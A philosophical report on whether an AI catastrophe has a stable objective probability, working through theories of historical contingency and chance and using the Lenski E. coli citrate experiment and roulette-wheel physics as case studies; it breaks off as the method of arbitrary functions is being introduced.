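# Historical contingency and whether AI catastrophe has a stable objective probability

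## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Historical contingency means that what happens depends on particular earlier events and could have gone another way. An objective probability, or chance, is a probability determined by facts about the world, whatever anyone thinks. When someone says that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 10%, a critic may reply that no such number exists. The critic argues that whether a catastrophe happens depends on the decisions of a few companies and governments, on accidents, and on discoveries nobody has made yet, which makes the outcome too contingent to have an objective probability.

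This is a stronger claim than the complaint that 10% is a bad guess, because the critic denies that there is a correct value to guess. If the critic is right, people who say 1% and people who say 90% may still differ in how well they have used their evidence, but no fact about the world makes either number correct. Otherwise, the two groups disagree about a fact, even if nobody can measure it.

In this report, AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, that AI causes by a stated date. A catastrophe by 2040 is also a catastrophe by 2100, so the probability for 2100 must be at least as high as the probability for 2040, and "10%" without a date is not yet a claim that could be true or false. People living through a loss of control could not tell from the event alone whether it was permanent. Extinction and permanent loss of control can each happen at most once,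 so anyone estimating their probability will never have a series of cases to count.

### Two senses of contingency

Much of the careful work on contingency comes from the philosophy of biology. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again, and he expected a very different result. Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, found two separate claims in what Gould wrote and drew a diagram for each. With A for an ancestral state and O for an outcome, they come to this:

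- Unpredictability: A leads to O or to O′.
- Causal dependence: A leads to O, and A′ leads to O′.

The unpredictability diagram shows one starting point and two possible outcomes. Beatty illustrates it with a computer simulation of random drift, which is change in how common a gene variant is due to chance in who reproduces. Two populations of 100 start with the same gene frequencies and, without natural selection, end with different ones.

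The causal-dependence diagram has two starting points, and the outcome depends on which was the actual one. Beatty contrasts this with a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, and you can't tell from its resting place where it started. Whales, however, show signs of their ancestry. Like fish, they have no legs, but they still have small, rudimentary pelvises because they descend from four-legged ancestors. With a different ancestor, natural selection would have acted on different variations and produced a different animal.

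Neither causal dependence nor unpredictability entails the other. A process could always reach the same outcome from a given starting point but reach different outcomes from different starting points, which gives causal dependence without unpredictability. Chance events along the way could also outweigh the starting point, so that A and A′ each lead sometimes to O and sometimes to O′, which gives unpredictability without causal dependence. Beatty notes that the two even work against each other, because random mutation makes the future somewhat independent of the past, while inherited constraints make the future depend on it. Both are incompatible with the view that natural selection in a given environment will produce the same result regardless of where a lineage begins.

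Beatty also combines them into a single definition, which he finds in use in the philosophy of history. On this definition, a sequence of events is historically contingent when the prior states are necessary, or strongly necessary, for the outcome but not sufficient to bring it about.

Ereshefsky and Turner's later paper, *Historicity and explanation*, has shorter names for the two parts. It calls an event "contingent upon" an earlier one when the event causally depends on the earlier one, and "contingent per se" when the event might not have happened or might have happened differently. An AI catastrophe would be contingent upon one company's decision to release a system if the catastrophe would not have occurred without that decision. It would be contingent per se if the world as it is today could either lead to a catastrophe or avoid one. The critic who calls history "too contingent" might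 mean either, and the consequences for probability may differ.

The label "unpredictability" is slightly misleading because it suggests a lack of knowledge. Wong's *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability* repeats an earlier warning that the claim is about how evolution behaves, not what biologists can foresee. Even when only one outcome is possible, it may be impossible for anyone to predict.

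Philosophers disagree about whether contingency requires indeterminism. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. A diagram with arrows from a single A to both O and O′ seems to contradict it. According to Wong, Beatty rejected that reading in 2006 and attributed the different outcomes from identical starting points to mutation and drift. Wong finds it "still somewhat of a mystery" why mutation and drift would not repeat themselves on each replay. Beatty later tied contingency directly to indeterminism. Ereshefsky and Turner think this unnecessarily takes a side in a metaphysical dispute. Their counterexample is a fair coin, which is random in the sense that heads and tails each have probability 0.5, even if many tiny physical influences determine every toss.

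Much of the disagreement seems to depend on how finely one describes A. If A is "a population of 100 with these gene frequencies", a vast number of exact physical arrangements fit the description, and they can lead to different outcomes even under deterministic laws. If A instead specifies the exact state of every particle, two outcomes are possible only where the laws are indeterministic. So a claim of contingency per se is incomplete until it specifies how the starting state is described, including when that state is "the world as it stands today".

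Two further notions of contingency have developed alongside Beatty's pair. In *Historical contingency*, Ben-Menahem (1997) calls an outcome more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. Sensitivity is high when small differences at the start produce large differences at the end. On this view, contingency comes in degrees and is compatible with determinism. Beatty complains in a later blog post, *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, that this leaves open where the small differences come from. He prefers the example of the film *Run Lola Run*, which repeatedly returns its heroine to the same telephone call. The starting point never changes, and chance events after the call produce small differences that grow into large ones.

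The other notion is path dependence, which the philosopher Eric Desjardins developed. A process is path dependent when the probability of a later outcome changes with the route the process has taken so far. Ereshefsky and Turner give an example in which a process goes from A to B1 and then to C1, with a rival branch at each step. If each step has probability 0.5, then C1 has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the first step instead has probability 0.2, the probability of C1 falls to 0.1. Once B1 has happened, the probability of C1 is 0.5. This already casts some doubt on the critic's objection, because path dependence in this sense is a relation among probabilities. Anyone who means path dependence by "too contingent" accepts that the probabilities exist and objects only that they change.

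### What a probability might be

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) opens with examples that include a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and a probability of roughly 0.0004 that a radium atom decays within a year, and then asks what makes such statements true or false. Four answers to that question matter for AI catastrophe.

Credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a friend tossed a fair coin yesterday and you don't know the result. Your credence in heads should be one half, although the result is already settled. People with opinions have credences, so the critic cannot sensibly deny that the speaker has one. The critic claims that nothing in the world corresponds to it.

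A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens, such as the fraction of heavy smokers who develop lung cancer. Frequencies are objective and anyone can count them, but they are not quite the same as chances. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), Lewis points out that a run of fair coin tosses has some chance of yielding any proportion of heads, so the proportion can differ from the chance. Imagining that the coin is tossed forever doesn't solve the problem, Lewis argues, because countless endless sequences might have resulted and there is no single one that would have.

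A propensity is a tendency, of a certain strength, for a physical situation to produce an outcome. On this view, an unstable atom has a disposition to decay within the year, much as a glass has a disposition to break, but the strength of the atom's disposition can be given as a number. A single atom can have a propensity on a single occasion, without reference to any other atoms, which makes the idea attractive for events that happen once.

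In *Possibility, chance and necessity*, Mellor (2000) holds that saying a horse has no chance of winning the Derby means that it in fact cannot win, and saying it has some chance means that it can. This factual kind of possibility comes in degrees, which chance measures. An event that might or might not happen would then be just the kind of event that has a chance between 0 and 1, which is the opposite of the critic's view. The weak point is the step from "it can happen" to "it can happen to a definite degree". This step assumes that every open outcome has a probability, and a physical system with several possible futures but no probabilities for them would refute that assumption.

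Propensities also have a problem with evidence. Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, calls them "epistemologically hopeless". He thinks any argument that observed statistics are a reliable guide to hidden propensities is invalid and usually circular. His alternative, which builds on Lewis's later work, is that the overall pattern of actual events fixes the chances. He compares the pattern to a black-and-white photograph of a grey wall. Every grain is either black or white, and in any large enough patch about 40% are white. A patch of 12 grains might contain 8 white ones or only 2, but across thirty such patches chosen without bias, close to 40% of the grains will be white. The greyness is a real feature of the photograph, and nobody needs to suppose a hidden tendency in each grain. In the same way, Hoefer holds, the chance of drawing a spade from a well-shuffled pack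 is a real feature of the pattern of actual events.

This view is more flexible than counting. Symmetry and simplicity can support a chance for events that seldom or never happen, and the chance may differ somewhat from the observed frequency. So on this view, the absence of an AI catastrophe so far does not settle the question. The view does require a chance set-up, a kind of situation that can recur and yields its outcomes with definite probabilities. The description of the set-up may be vague, as in "a fair coin is flipped decently well", as long as it clearly includes many events and clearly excludes many others.

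Hoefer argues that if he flips a fair coin, the probability of heads is one half, but that there is typically no objective probability that he flips it at all. The flip is a well-defined set-up, and his decision to flip usually isn't part of one. This distinction gives the critic a better argument than the word "contingent" does. An AI catastrophe would depend on many decisions, and the critic can ask whether they are more like the flip or the decision to flip.

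### How chance bears on belief

Chance and credence are different things, but one rule connects them, and both Lewis and Hoefer treat it as the main thing anyone knows about chance. Lewis named it the Principal Principle. In plain words: if all you know about whether something will happen is its chance, your credence should equal that chance. In symbols,

Cr(A | X and E) = x.

Here Cr is a reasonable person's credence, A is the outcome, X is the proposition that the chance of A is x, and E is whatever else the person knows, provided it is admissible. Evidence is admissible if it bears on the outcome only by bearing on its chance.

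A coin example shows why that restriction matters. Suppose you are certain that a coin is fair. You then learn that its centre of mass is off, that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and that duplicates of it land heads about 90% of the time. Lewis says that if you remain certain that the chance of heads is 50%, your credence in heads should still be 50%, because this evidence matters only through what it indicates about the chance. (He concedes that such certainty may be unreasonable.) But if a trustworthy witness reports seeing the coin land heads, your credence should rise to nearly 100%. The report is inadmissible because it tells you about the outcome directly.

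People seldom know a chance for certain, and the principle covers that case too. Lewis imagines someone with credence 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, credence 22% that it is 35%, and credence 51% that it is 80%. That person's credence in heads should be the weighted average:

(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62.

The result is 62%, which the person is sure is not the chance. The same can happen with AI catastrophe. A speaker who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should say 10%, despite not believing that the chance is 10%. An objection to "the chance is 10%" therefore does not apply to anyone who offers the figure as an average over rival views of how dangerous AI is. However, the critic can adapt the objection with little change by replying that the chances of 1% and 19% used in the average do not exist either.

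The Principal Principle also shows how an objective probability would be useful. If AI catastrophe has an objective chance, anyone who knew it and had no better information would be mistaken to hold any other credence. If no such chance exists, the principle doesn't apply. We could still criticise credences for conflicting with one another or ignoring evidence, but not for failing to match an objective chance. Most people would say that a bent coin tossed by a sealed machine has a chance of landing heads even if nobody has measured its bias. Similarly, it is reasonable to say that we have no way of finding out the probability of AI catastrophe, but this doesn't imply that no such probability exists.

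### Four demands on a stable probability

To ask whether AI catastrophe has a *stable* objective probability is to ask for several things at once. They can come apart, so each needs a name:

1. Existence: there is an objective probability at all.
2. Uniqueness: there is only one, and it does not vary with how one classifies the event.
3. Robustness: it survives small changes in the assumptions about the starting state.
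4. Constancy: it does not change over time.

An objective probability has to exist before the other requirements make sense. If Hoefer is right, there is no objective probability that he will decide to flip his coin. A probability can exist even if it is hard to estimate. A contingent event can also have one, unless someone can show how its contingency prevents this.

Uniqueness may fail when people infer a probability from a frequency. For example, a heavy smoker may belong to a family in which lung cancer is rare. The rate among heavy smokers and the rate in the family are both objective, but they give different probabilities of lung cancer for the same person. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and it is likely to be severe for an event as unusual as an AI catastrophe. A failure of uniqueness leaves several probabilities for the same event, unlike a failure of existence,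 which leaves none.

A bowl with two wells, which Wong uses for a different purpose, illustrates robustness. A marble released left of the central ridge ends in the left well, and one released to the right ends in the right well. If the releases are spread evenly over a strip that reaches 100 millimetres either side of the ridge, the probability of the right well is one half. Sliding the strip one millimetre to the right raises that probability only to 101/200, or 50.5%. If the strip reaches only one millimetre either side of the ridge, the probability is again one half, but the same slide puts every release on the right and raises the probability to 1. In both cases the outcome for a marble near the ridge is extremely sensitive to where it is released, but the probability is sensitive to assumptions about the releases only in the second case. Sensitivity of the outcome is therefore a different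 property from fragility of the probability, and an argument from the first to the second needs a further premise.

Constancy is the strictest of the demands, and some chances fail it even though they change according to a rule. Lewis describes a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start. By 11:30 the walker has strayed into a region from which the centre is hard to reach, and the chance has dropped to 26%. After some luckier turns it is 78% at 11:45. The walker reaches the centre at 11:49, and the chance is 100% from then on. The rule is that the possible values at 11:30, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the 42% of 11:00.

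Hoefer does not accept that chances change. He prefers to say that yesterday's coin toss had a chance of one half of landing heads and still has it, though he now knows that it landed tails. On his view, the chance belongs to the set-up and stays the same as time passes. In the labyrinth example, "entering at 11:00" and "standing in the bad region at 11:30" would be two set-ups, with fixed chances of 42% and 26% respectively. For AI catastrophe, both ways of speaking lead to much the same practical advice, which is to state the starting point for the probability, because the probability of catastrophe by 2100 given the world of 2020 is a different quantity from the probability given the world of 2026.

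A chance can fail constancy and still exist. The walker's chance has a correct value at every moment, although that value changes. At 11:30 it is 26%, so a friend who knows exactly where the walker is and still says 42% is wrong. If existence failed, there would be no correct value at any moment, and the friend could not be wrong about the chance whatever figure he gave. Similarly, if the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5% last year and is 12% now, last year's estimate of 5% was correct when it was made. A critic who points out that the odds will shift with the next election, accident or laboratory decision has given a good reason to doubt constancy, but not yet a reason to doubt existence.

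## The replayed tape of life and the E. coli experiment

Stephen Jay Gould's replay comes from *Wonderful Life* (1989), his book about the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils roughly 500 million years old. Blount (2011) retells the argument in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, a dissertation on replayed evolution in bacteria. The Burgess animals had a far greater range of body plans than living animals have. Most of those body plans died out, and any of them could have left descendants very unlike modern animals. Gould thought luck had largely decided which ones survived, so he expected replays of life's tape to turn out very differently. He reasoned that if every replay resembled the original, then what happened more or less had to happen.

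Gould described the replay in two ways, in passages that Wong has collected. In some, the starting point stays the same. Gould writes that contingency rules out a repetition "even from an identical starting point", and he proposes to "replay the tape a million times from a Burgess beginning". In others, he says that a replay "altered by an apparently insignificant jot or tittle at the outset" would have had an entirely different outcome. The same-start replay matches Beatty's unpredictability, and the altered replay matches his causal dependence. Wong suspects that Gould moved between them so casually because he expected a different outcome either way.

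If animals with backbones appeared in 30,000 of a million replays, most people would say that backbones had a probability of about 3% from a Burgess start. So even the highly contingent history Gould described looks like a repeated experiment with a success rate. But nobody can replay the tape to find that rate, and Gould gave little reason to expect any particular value. The probability of a different outcome depends on whether the survivors were a random sample of the Burgess animals, as Gould claimed. Wong points out in *This View of Contingent Life* that Gould never justified this claim.

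Gould's opponents think the replays would look much alike. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues that evolution can take many routes but leads to only a few outcomes. Zachary Blount, who wrote the dissertation, describes some of the evidence in American Scientist (2017), including the case of anoles, small lizards that live across the Caribbean. Each of the larger islands has long-legged anoles that run on the ground, short-limbed ones that live on twigs, and several other types. Jonathan Losos and his colleagues showed in 1998 that the twig anoles of one island are almost never close relatives of the twig anoles of another. The same types had evolved separately on each island, despite the islands' different histories.

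### An outcome can depend on its past and still be inevitable

Wong objects mainly that several earlier accounts of contingency let an outcome be both contingent and inevitable. Suppose wings can evolve only in animals with a certain body plan. Wings then causally depend on that body plan, so these accounts count them as contingent. But if the body plan appears in every replay and always leads to wings, wings are also inevitable.

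He makes the same point with trains. For a passenger at St Pancras station in London, reaching Paris by train may depend on passing through Lille. The destination is also sensitive to a small difference at the start, because the platforms lie side by side and a passenger who takes a few steps the wrong way can end up in Amsterdam. Even so, passengers for Paris nearly always get there, because they read the signs, listen to the announcements and travel on reliable trains.

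Wong uses two quantities to explain what has gone wrong. Trajectory propensity is the probability that a system follows a particular route. He defines it as the product of the probabilities of the states along the route, so a single improbable state lowers it. (For the multiplication to work, each probability after the first must be conditional on the earlier states.) Counterfactual robustness is the extent to which an outcome would still occur if earlier conditions changed. A second line to Paris would make arriving there more robust, because closing the first line would not prevent it. How often anyone needs the second line depends on the first line's reliability, which is a matter of trajectory propensity.

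The bowl with two wells, in which a marble settles on whichever side it was released, comes from this part of Wong's argument. Gravity and the shape of the bowl explain why the release point matters, but they don't affect where the experimenter releases the marble. If a right-handed experimenter consistently releases it on the right, it will almost certainly end in the right well, even though the outcome is sensitive to the starting position.

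The origin of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, may be a similar case. RNA is built from four chemical bases. Wong cites studies suggesting that formamide, a simple compound, tends to produce exactly those four, and that the early Earth had plenty of it. Life might have been very different with other bases, but if the chemistry made these four likely, life's dependence on them gives little reason to expect a different result on a replay.

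An outcome that depended on one event, or on a tiny difference, could easily have gone the other way only if that event or difference was itself uncertain. The philosophers Russell Powell and Carlos Mariscal, who treat contingency as sensitivity to initial conditions, therefore added a requirement that the initial conditions have a low objective probability. This solves the problem, but it makes probability part of the definition of contingency.

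### Contingency as a probability within a range

Wong does the same openly, defining an outcome as contingent if and only if its objective probability is strictly between 0 and 1 within a specified modal range, which is the set of actual and possible scenarios that the claim covers. The lower the probability, the more contingent the outcome. Oddly, this means that an outcome with a probability of 7% counts as highly contingent while its failure to occur, at 93%, counts as hardly contingent, although both describe the same open question.

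In his worked example, event A1 has a probability of 0.4. If A1 happens, B1 follows with probability 0.3, and if B1 happens, the outcome O1 follows with probability 0.6. For now, we can assume there is no other way to reach O1.

| What has happened so far | Probability of O1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.072 |
| A1 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| A1 and B1 | 0.6 |

Each step that occurs removes one factor and raises the probability. Going back in time lowers it, since each extra uncertain step is another point where evolution could go elsewhere. Wong then adds two more routes to O1 and sums the three products, for a total of 0.14. (The passage gives the first route's share as 0.0072, which seems to be a misprint for 0.072.) The total reflects both trajectory propensity and counterfactual robustness, because Wong multiplies the probabilities along each route and then adds the results.

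The figures 0.072, 0.18 and 0.6 do not conflict, because they belong to different modal ranges. The widest range includes scenarios in which A1 never happens, and the narrowest includes only those in which both A1 and B1 have happened. Wong says that specifying a modal range amounts to specifying a reference class, the set of cases used to determine a probability. He introduced the term in *The evolutionary contingency thesis and evolutionary idiosyncrasies* (2019), where he argues that a contingency claim without a modal range is not fully defined.

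Some disputes about contingency become clearer once people state which range of histories they mean. Conway Morris claims that humans were inevitable once life had begun on Earth, but he leaves open whether life was likely to begin. The probability of humans could therefore be close to 1 among histories in which life has begun but very low among histories that start from a young, lifeless planet. Gould accepted that crustaceans had repeatedly evolved similar feeding appendages, because they shared inherited ways of developing, but he thought those ways of developing could easily have been different. He was therefore denying contingency only among histories in which crustaceans already had them, and asserting it among the wider range of histories that start earlier.

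So anyone who calls an outcome contingent in Wong's sense is saying that it has an objective probability relative to a range. Wong says that the choice of range depends on the theorist's project and the available evidence, but once the range is chosen, the probability within it is supposed to be a matter of fact. His account therefore assumes that an outcome has an objective probability, but gives reason to doubt that it has only one.

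### Whether Wong has shown that the probabilities exist

A modal range is a set of scenarios, which does not determine a probability without weights for those scenarios. Suppose a range contains histories with a helpful precursor, in which an outcome has a probability of 0.6, and histories without it, in which the probability is 0.1. The same range gives an overall probability of 0.35 if the two kinds of history are equally common, and 0.15 if nine histories in ten lack the precursor.

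Wong offers two ways of thinking about the weights. One is to divide the number of scenarios in which the outcome occurs by the total number of scenarios. That works for a dozen flasks in a laboratory but not for an infinite range of possible histories, and Wong notes the corresponding problem for possible worlds. The other is to imagine an infinite collection of copies of the system, in various states, and pick one at random. But to pick at random from an infinite collection, we must first specify how probable the different states are.

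The marble example has the same difficulty. A critic might say that the experimenter's handedness is another starting condition and belongs in the model. Wong replies that there would then be a probability of being right-handed. He concludes that whatever we treat as the initial conditions, "there will be some nomic probability for those initial conditions" ("nomic" means due to the laws of nature). He can appeal to population statistics for handedness, but he has no comparable evidence for initial conditions in general. Someone who thinks history is too contingent for probabilities would deny exactly this general claim.

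Wong also changes the idea he starts from. He first calls a biological form evitable if there is at least one scenario in the range in which it does not evolve, a definition that involves no numbers. He then defines contingency as having a probability between 0 and 1, and says that this satisfies the demand for evitability. It does, since an outcome with a probability of 0.6 can fail to occur. But an outcome might be able to go either way without having a probability, and Wong's definition would not count it as contingent. Defining contingency this way doesn't show that every outcome that could go either way has a probability. Mellor takes the same step from "it can happen" to "it can happen to a definite degree".

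Wong assumes, at least in general, that the probabilities exist. This is less of a problem for his project than it sounds, because he aims to clarify what biologists mean by contingency and explicitly leaves open both determinism and the interpretation of probability. He also points out that evolutionary biologists measure many probabilities. For example, they count how often each mutation arises from a given starting state, which gives a probability within a very narrow range. Whether a wider range also has a probability must be settled case by case, and one laboratory has been able to replay evolution and count the outcomes.

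### Twelve populations from one ancestor

Richard Lenski began his long-term experiment in 1988 with twelve initially identical populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each lives in a flask of broth with a little glucose for food. Every day a researcher moves 1% of each population, about 3 million cells, into fresh broth. The cells multiply a hundredfold by the next day, which takes six to seven generations. Every 75 days, or about 500 generations, the laboratory freezes a sample of each population. Freezing doesn't kill the bacteria, so researchers can revive ancestors from almost any point in the experiment.

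The experiment runs Gould's same-start replay twelve times in parallel. The environment never changes and no new bacteria arrive. The populations can still diverge because they acquire different mutations, at different times and in different orders, and one mutation can alter the effect of the next. Even a helpful mutation disappears if all its carriers happen to be in the 99% of the bacteria that the researcher leaves behind.

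The populations remained similar in many respects. All twelve became fitter, at first quickly and then more slowly, and all now have larger cells. Half of them evolved defects in DNA repair, which made them accumulate mutations faster. Only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate. The broth had contained citrate from the beginning, to help the bacteria take up iron, but *E. coli* normally can't use it as food when oxygen is present. Microbiologists use that inability to help identify the species.

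Tim Cooper, a postdoctoral researcher, noticed the change in January 2003, when one flask was much cloudier than the other eleven. Later analysis showed that weak citrate users had appeared shortly before generation 31,500. Stronger ones took over after generation 33,000, and the population grew several times larger. According to *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit^+^ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025), no other population had evolved the same ability after roughly another twenty years.

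One experiment, with one modal range, produced larger cells in all twelve populations, DNA repair defects in six and citrate use in one. These frequencies fit Wong's idea that contingency comes in degrees and belongs to particular outcomes rather than to evolution as a whole. But twelve populations are too few to estimate the probabilities precisely. With one success in twelve, a 95% confidence interval for the probability of citrate use runs from about 0.2% to 38%. The count also doesn't show why the trait was so rare.

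Two explanations were compatible with only one of the twelve populations evolving to use citrate. The trait might have needed an extremely rare mutation that any cell, in any population and at any time, had the same tiny chance of acquiring, and one population got lucky. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* puts that chance at about one in ten trillion per bacterium per generation. Alternatively, the population might have acquired one or more earlier mutations that made citrate use easier to evolve.

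### Replaying from the freezer

In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) used the frozen samples to decide between the two explanations. They revived bacteria from different points in the population's history, starting with the original ancestor, and tested whether their descendants would evolve citrate use again. If the rate had always been the same, bacteria from every period should evolve it equally often. If earlier mutations had raised the rate, later bacteria should evolve it more often than early ones.

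For example, suppose researchers test equal numbers of cells from early and late ancestors and find ten new citrate users, all from late ancestors. If the rate were constant, each would be equally likely to come from either group, so the probability that all ten came from the late group would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Researchers can run this test without knowing the rate.

In the real experiments, Blount reports in his dissertation, no citrate user appeared among 8.4 × 10¹² cells of the original ancestor or among 9 × 10¹² cells from 60 clones, each grown from a single cell, sampled from the first 15,000 generations. Later clones evolved citrate use significantly more often. Blount and his colleagues concluded that at least one earlier mutation had "potentiated" the trait, meaning that it had raised the rate from practically inaccessible to very low but high enough to matter. The abstract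 of the 2008 paper, quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008), dates this change to no later than generation 20,000 and says it was not a general increase in the mutation rate.

The dependence on an earlier event showed up here as a difference between two probabilities. With C for the appearance of citrate use, the finding is

Pr(C | later genetic background) > Pr(C | early genetic background).

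This is contingency upon an antecedent, and the researchers detected it by counting, before they knew which mutations were responsible. The experiments also show contingency per se, because even the favourable clones produced citrate users only occasionally. The outcome still had a rate despite both kinds of contingency. If the rates had not been stable enough to compare, the researchers could not have distinguished between the two explanations.

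The zero counts for ancestors from before generation 20,000 show only that their rate of evolving citrate use was too low to produce a success in the number of cells tested. Wong goes further and writes that they were unable to evolve the trait. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that each of the 1.74 × 10¹³ early cells had an independent chance of one in ten trillion of evolving it. The expected number of citrate users would be 1.74, and the probability of seeing none would be e^(−1.74), or about 18%. Even at that rate, the early results alone would not be very surprising. The evidence for potentiation comes from the contrast with the later clones.

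Unlike most students of history, the researchers could also revive the same ancestors in the same kind of environment as often as they liked. In Hoefer's terms, they had a chance set-up. They measured how often citrate use arose from particular points in this population's history, not the probability that a population starting in 1988 would follow the whole path to it.

### What the earlier mutations did

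Blount and his colleagues then sequenced the genomes of 29 clones to find out what had happened. *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is silent when oxygen is present. In the successful lineage, an accidental duplication placed a copy of *citT* next to a stretch of DNA that switches genes on in the presence of oxygen. Further copies then strengthened the trait. (Wong describes *citT* itself as the rare precursor that arose around generation 20,000. This seems to be a mistake, since the gene was there from the start and its duplication was the step that produced the trait.)

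The population contained three lineages that had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the duplication. All three included bacteria that could evolve citrate use, some more readily than others. Blount took this as a sign that several mutations had contributed. Blount and his colleagues (2012) distinguished two ways such mutations could help. They could make the decisive mutation physically more likely, or change the cell so that the decisive mutation had an effect.

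More recent work has added a third possibility, about what happens to a citrate user once it exists. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, summarise the evidence. Early in the experiment, some bacteria in this population adapted to feed on acetate, a waste product that other bacteria release. Access to citrate seems to have been harmful before that adaptation, but was slightly beneficial afterwards. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argue that the population also had to keep its potential to evolve the trait until competition among other beneficial mutations subsided. As such mutations became rarer, a weak citrate user had a better chance of surviving long enough to improve.

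The probability that citrate users establish themselves is therefore the probability that the decisive mutation arises multiplied by the probability that its carriers survive if it does, much like the product in Wong's chain. The early replays pointed to a change in the first probability, and the later studies give more weight to the second. Researchers have revised their account of how the antecedents worked, but still describe them as changing how likely the trait was to appear and persist.

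### The dispute over direct selection

*Rapid evolution of citrate utilization by Escherichia coli by direct selection* (Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich, 2016), from a group at the University of Idaho, challenged the claim that history mattered to the evolution of citrate use. The group tested Lenski's strain, known as B, and another common strain, K-12, with citrate as the only source of carbon, whereas Lenski had also supplied glucose. Minnich and Hovde later reported that citrate users arose within 12 to 100 generations, through the same class of mutation as in Lenski's flask. The group also repeated Lenski's procedure with weekly instead of daily transfers, and citrate users appeared after one or two weeks. The biology blog Sandwalk (2016) quotes the group's conclusion that the rarity of Lenski's mutant was "an artifact of the experimental conditions".

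Their explanation is that selection kept switching on and off. Extra copies of *citT* arise often but are easily lost. They help a cell once the glucose has run out and only citrate remains. With a transfer every 24 hours, cells that carry them have little time to multiply before fresh glucose arrives and the advantage disappears. A longer wait lets these cells become numerous, so one of them is more likely to acquire the final rearrangement. Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, also proposed intermittent selection as an alternative to historical contingency.

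Blount and Lenski answered in an essay on Lenski's blog. According to Sandwalk, they disputed the claims about how rapidly the trait had evolved, among other points. Minnich and Hovde say that Lenski and others still question the relevance of experiments run under different conditions, because these do not show how the trait arose in Lenski's flasks. In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, a report for *The Scientist*, Taylor judged that the wider debate over what the results meant for evolutionary theory was more about semantics than science.

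Wong's modal range helps separate the two findings. The Idaho group changed the conditions and showed that *E. coli* can evolve citrate use quickly and repeatedly when citrate is the only food or the transfers are far apart. That refutes the claim that *E. coli* needs a rare historical accident to evolve the trait, whatever the conditions. In the 2008 replays, late ancestors evolved citrate use more often than early ones. Intermittent selection can explain why the wait in Lenski's flasks was so long, but it can't by itself explain the difference between early and late ancestors, because they faced the same conditions.

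Minnich and Hovde also argue that strain B needs two mutations to make full use of citrate, because it has a defect that K-12 lacks. They put the probability of switching on *citT* at about 10⁻⁵ and that of compensating for the defect at about 10⁻⁹, or somewhat less, which gives about 10⁻¹⁴ for both. They estimate that some 10¹⁴ cells had lived by generation 33,000, so they would expect about one success even without historical contingency.

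The calculation is not decisive, because its prediction depends on whether 10¹⁴ is the number of cells in each population or in all twelve together. If it is the number in each, the expected number of successes is one per population, and about 63% of the populations, or seven or eight of the twelve, should have had at least one. Only one did. If it is the total, the prediction fits. Either way, a constant probability would not make late ancestors more likely to evolve the trait than early ones. Late ancestors would be more likely to evolve it if they already carried one of the two mutations, but then an earlier mutation would have raised the probability of the trait, which is the dependence that Blount and his colleagues had claimed.

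An outcome can be repeatable and still depend on an earlier event, if that event is repeatable too. Part of the disagreement comes from treating repeatability as evidence against contingency. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) also reports frequent historical contingency. It counts a mutation as contingent when its benefit depends significantly on earlier beneficial mutations, regardless of how likely those earlier mutations were.

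Minnich and Hovde end by suggesting that if Lenski had started with K-12, all twelve flasks would probably have become citrate users quickly, and nobody would be arguing about contingency. They intend this as an argument against contingency, but it implies that the outcome depended causally on the starting strain. With K-12, the probability of citrate use in a given flask would have been close to 1 instead of very low.

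## The roulette wheel and the tossed coin

Blount and his colleagues inferred the effect of earlier mutations by counting how often bacteria from different periods evolved citrate use. Such counts don't explain why a process that depends on accidents should have a steady rate. Roulette wheels and coins are better for explaining this, because their physics is simple enough to work out. The case of Wong's railway passengers showed that an outcome can be sensitive to small differences and still be practically certain. The colour on a roulette wheel is sensitive to much smaller differences, which is part of why the probability of red is so stable.

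A simplified roulette wheel has 36 equal sectors, alternately red and black, and a fixed pointer at the rim that indicates a colour when the wheel stops. In this model, the starting speed completely determines the result, and friction slows the wheel at a constant rate, so the angle it turns through is proportional to the square of the starting speed. On a spin of ten turns, an extra 0.14% of speed carries the wheel one sector further and changes the result from red to black, and no ordinary person can control a spin that finely.

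### From a spread of speeds to one probability

Johannes von Kries, a German physiologist, published the basic explanation in 1886. Rosenthal (2016), in *Johannes von Kries's Range Conception, the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, describes his example, in which someone pushes a ball down a long, smooth channel painted with narrow black and white stripes of equal width. Von Kries needed to assume only that the ball is almost equally likely to stop on neighbouring stripes. Each black stripe then has about the same probability as the white one beside it, so over the whole channel each colour has a probability of about one half. He denied that all the stripes are equally likely, because human pushes have a typical strength and the 500th stripe and the 10,000th will hardly have the same probability. He also refused to argue that black and white must be equally likely because we know of no reason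 to prefer either.

Henri Poincaré and Eberhard Hopf later supplied the mathematics for what became known as the method of arbitrary functions. De Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, sets it out for a wheel like ours, and the reasoning has four steps:

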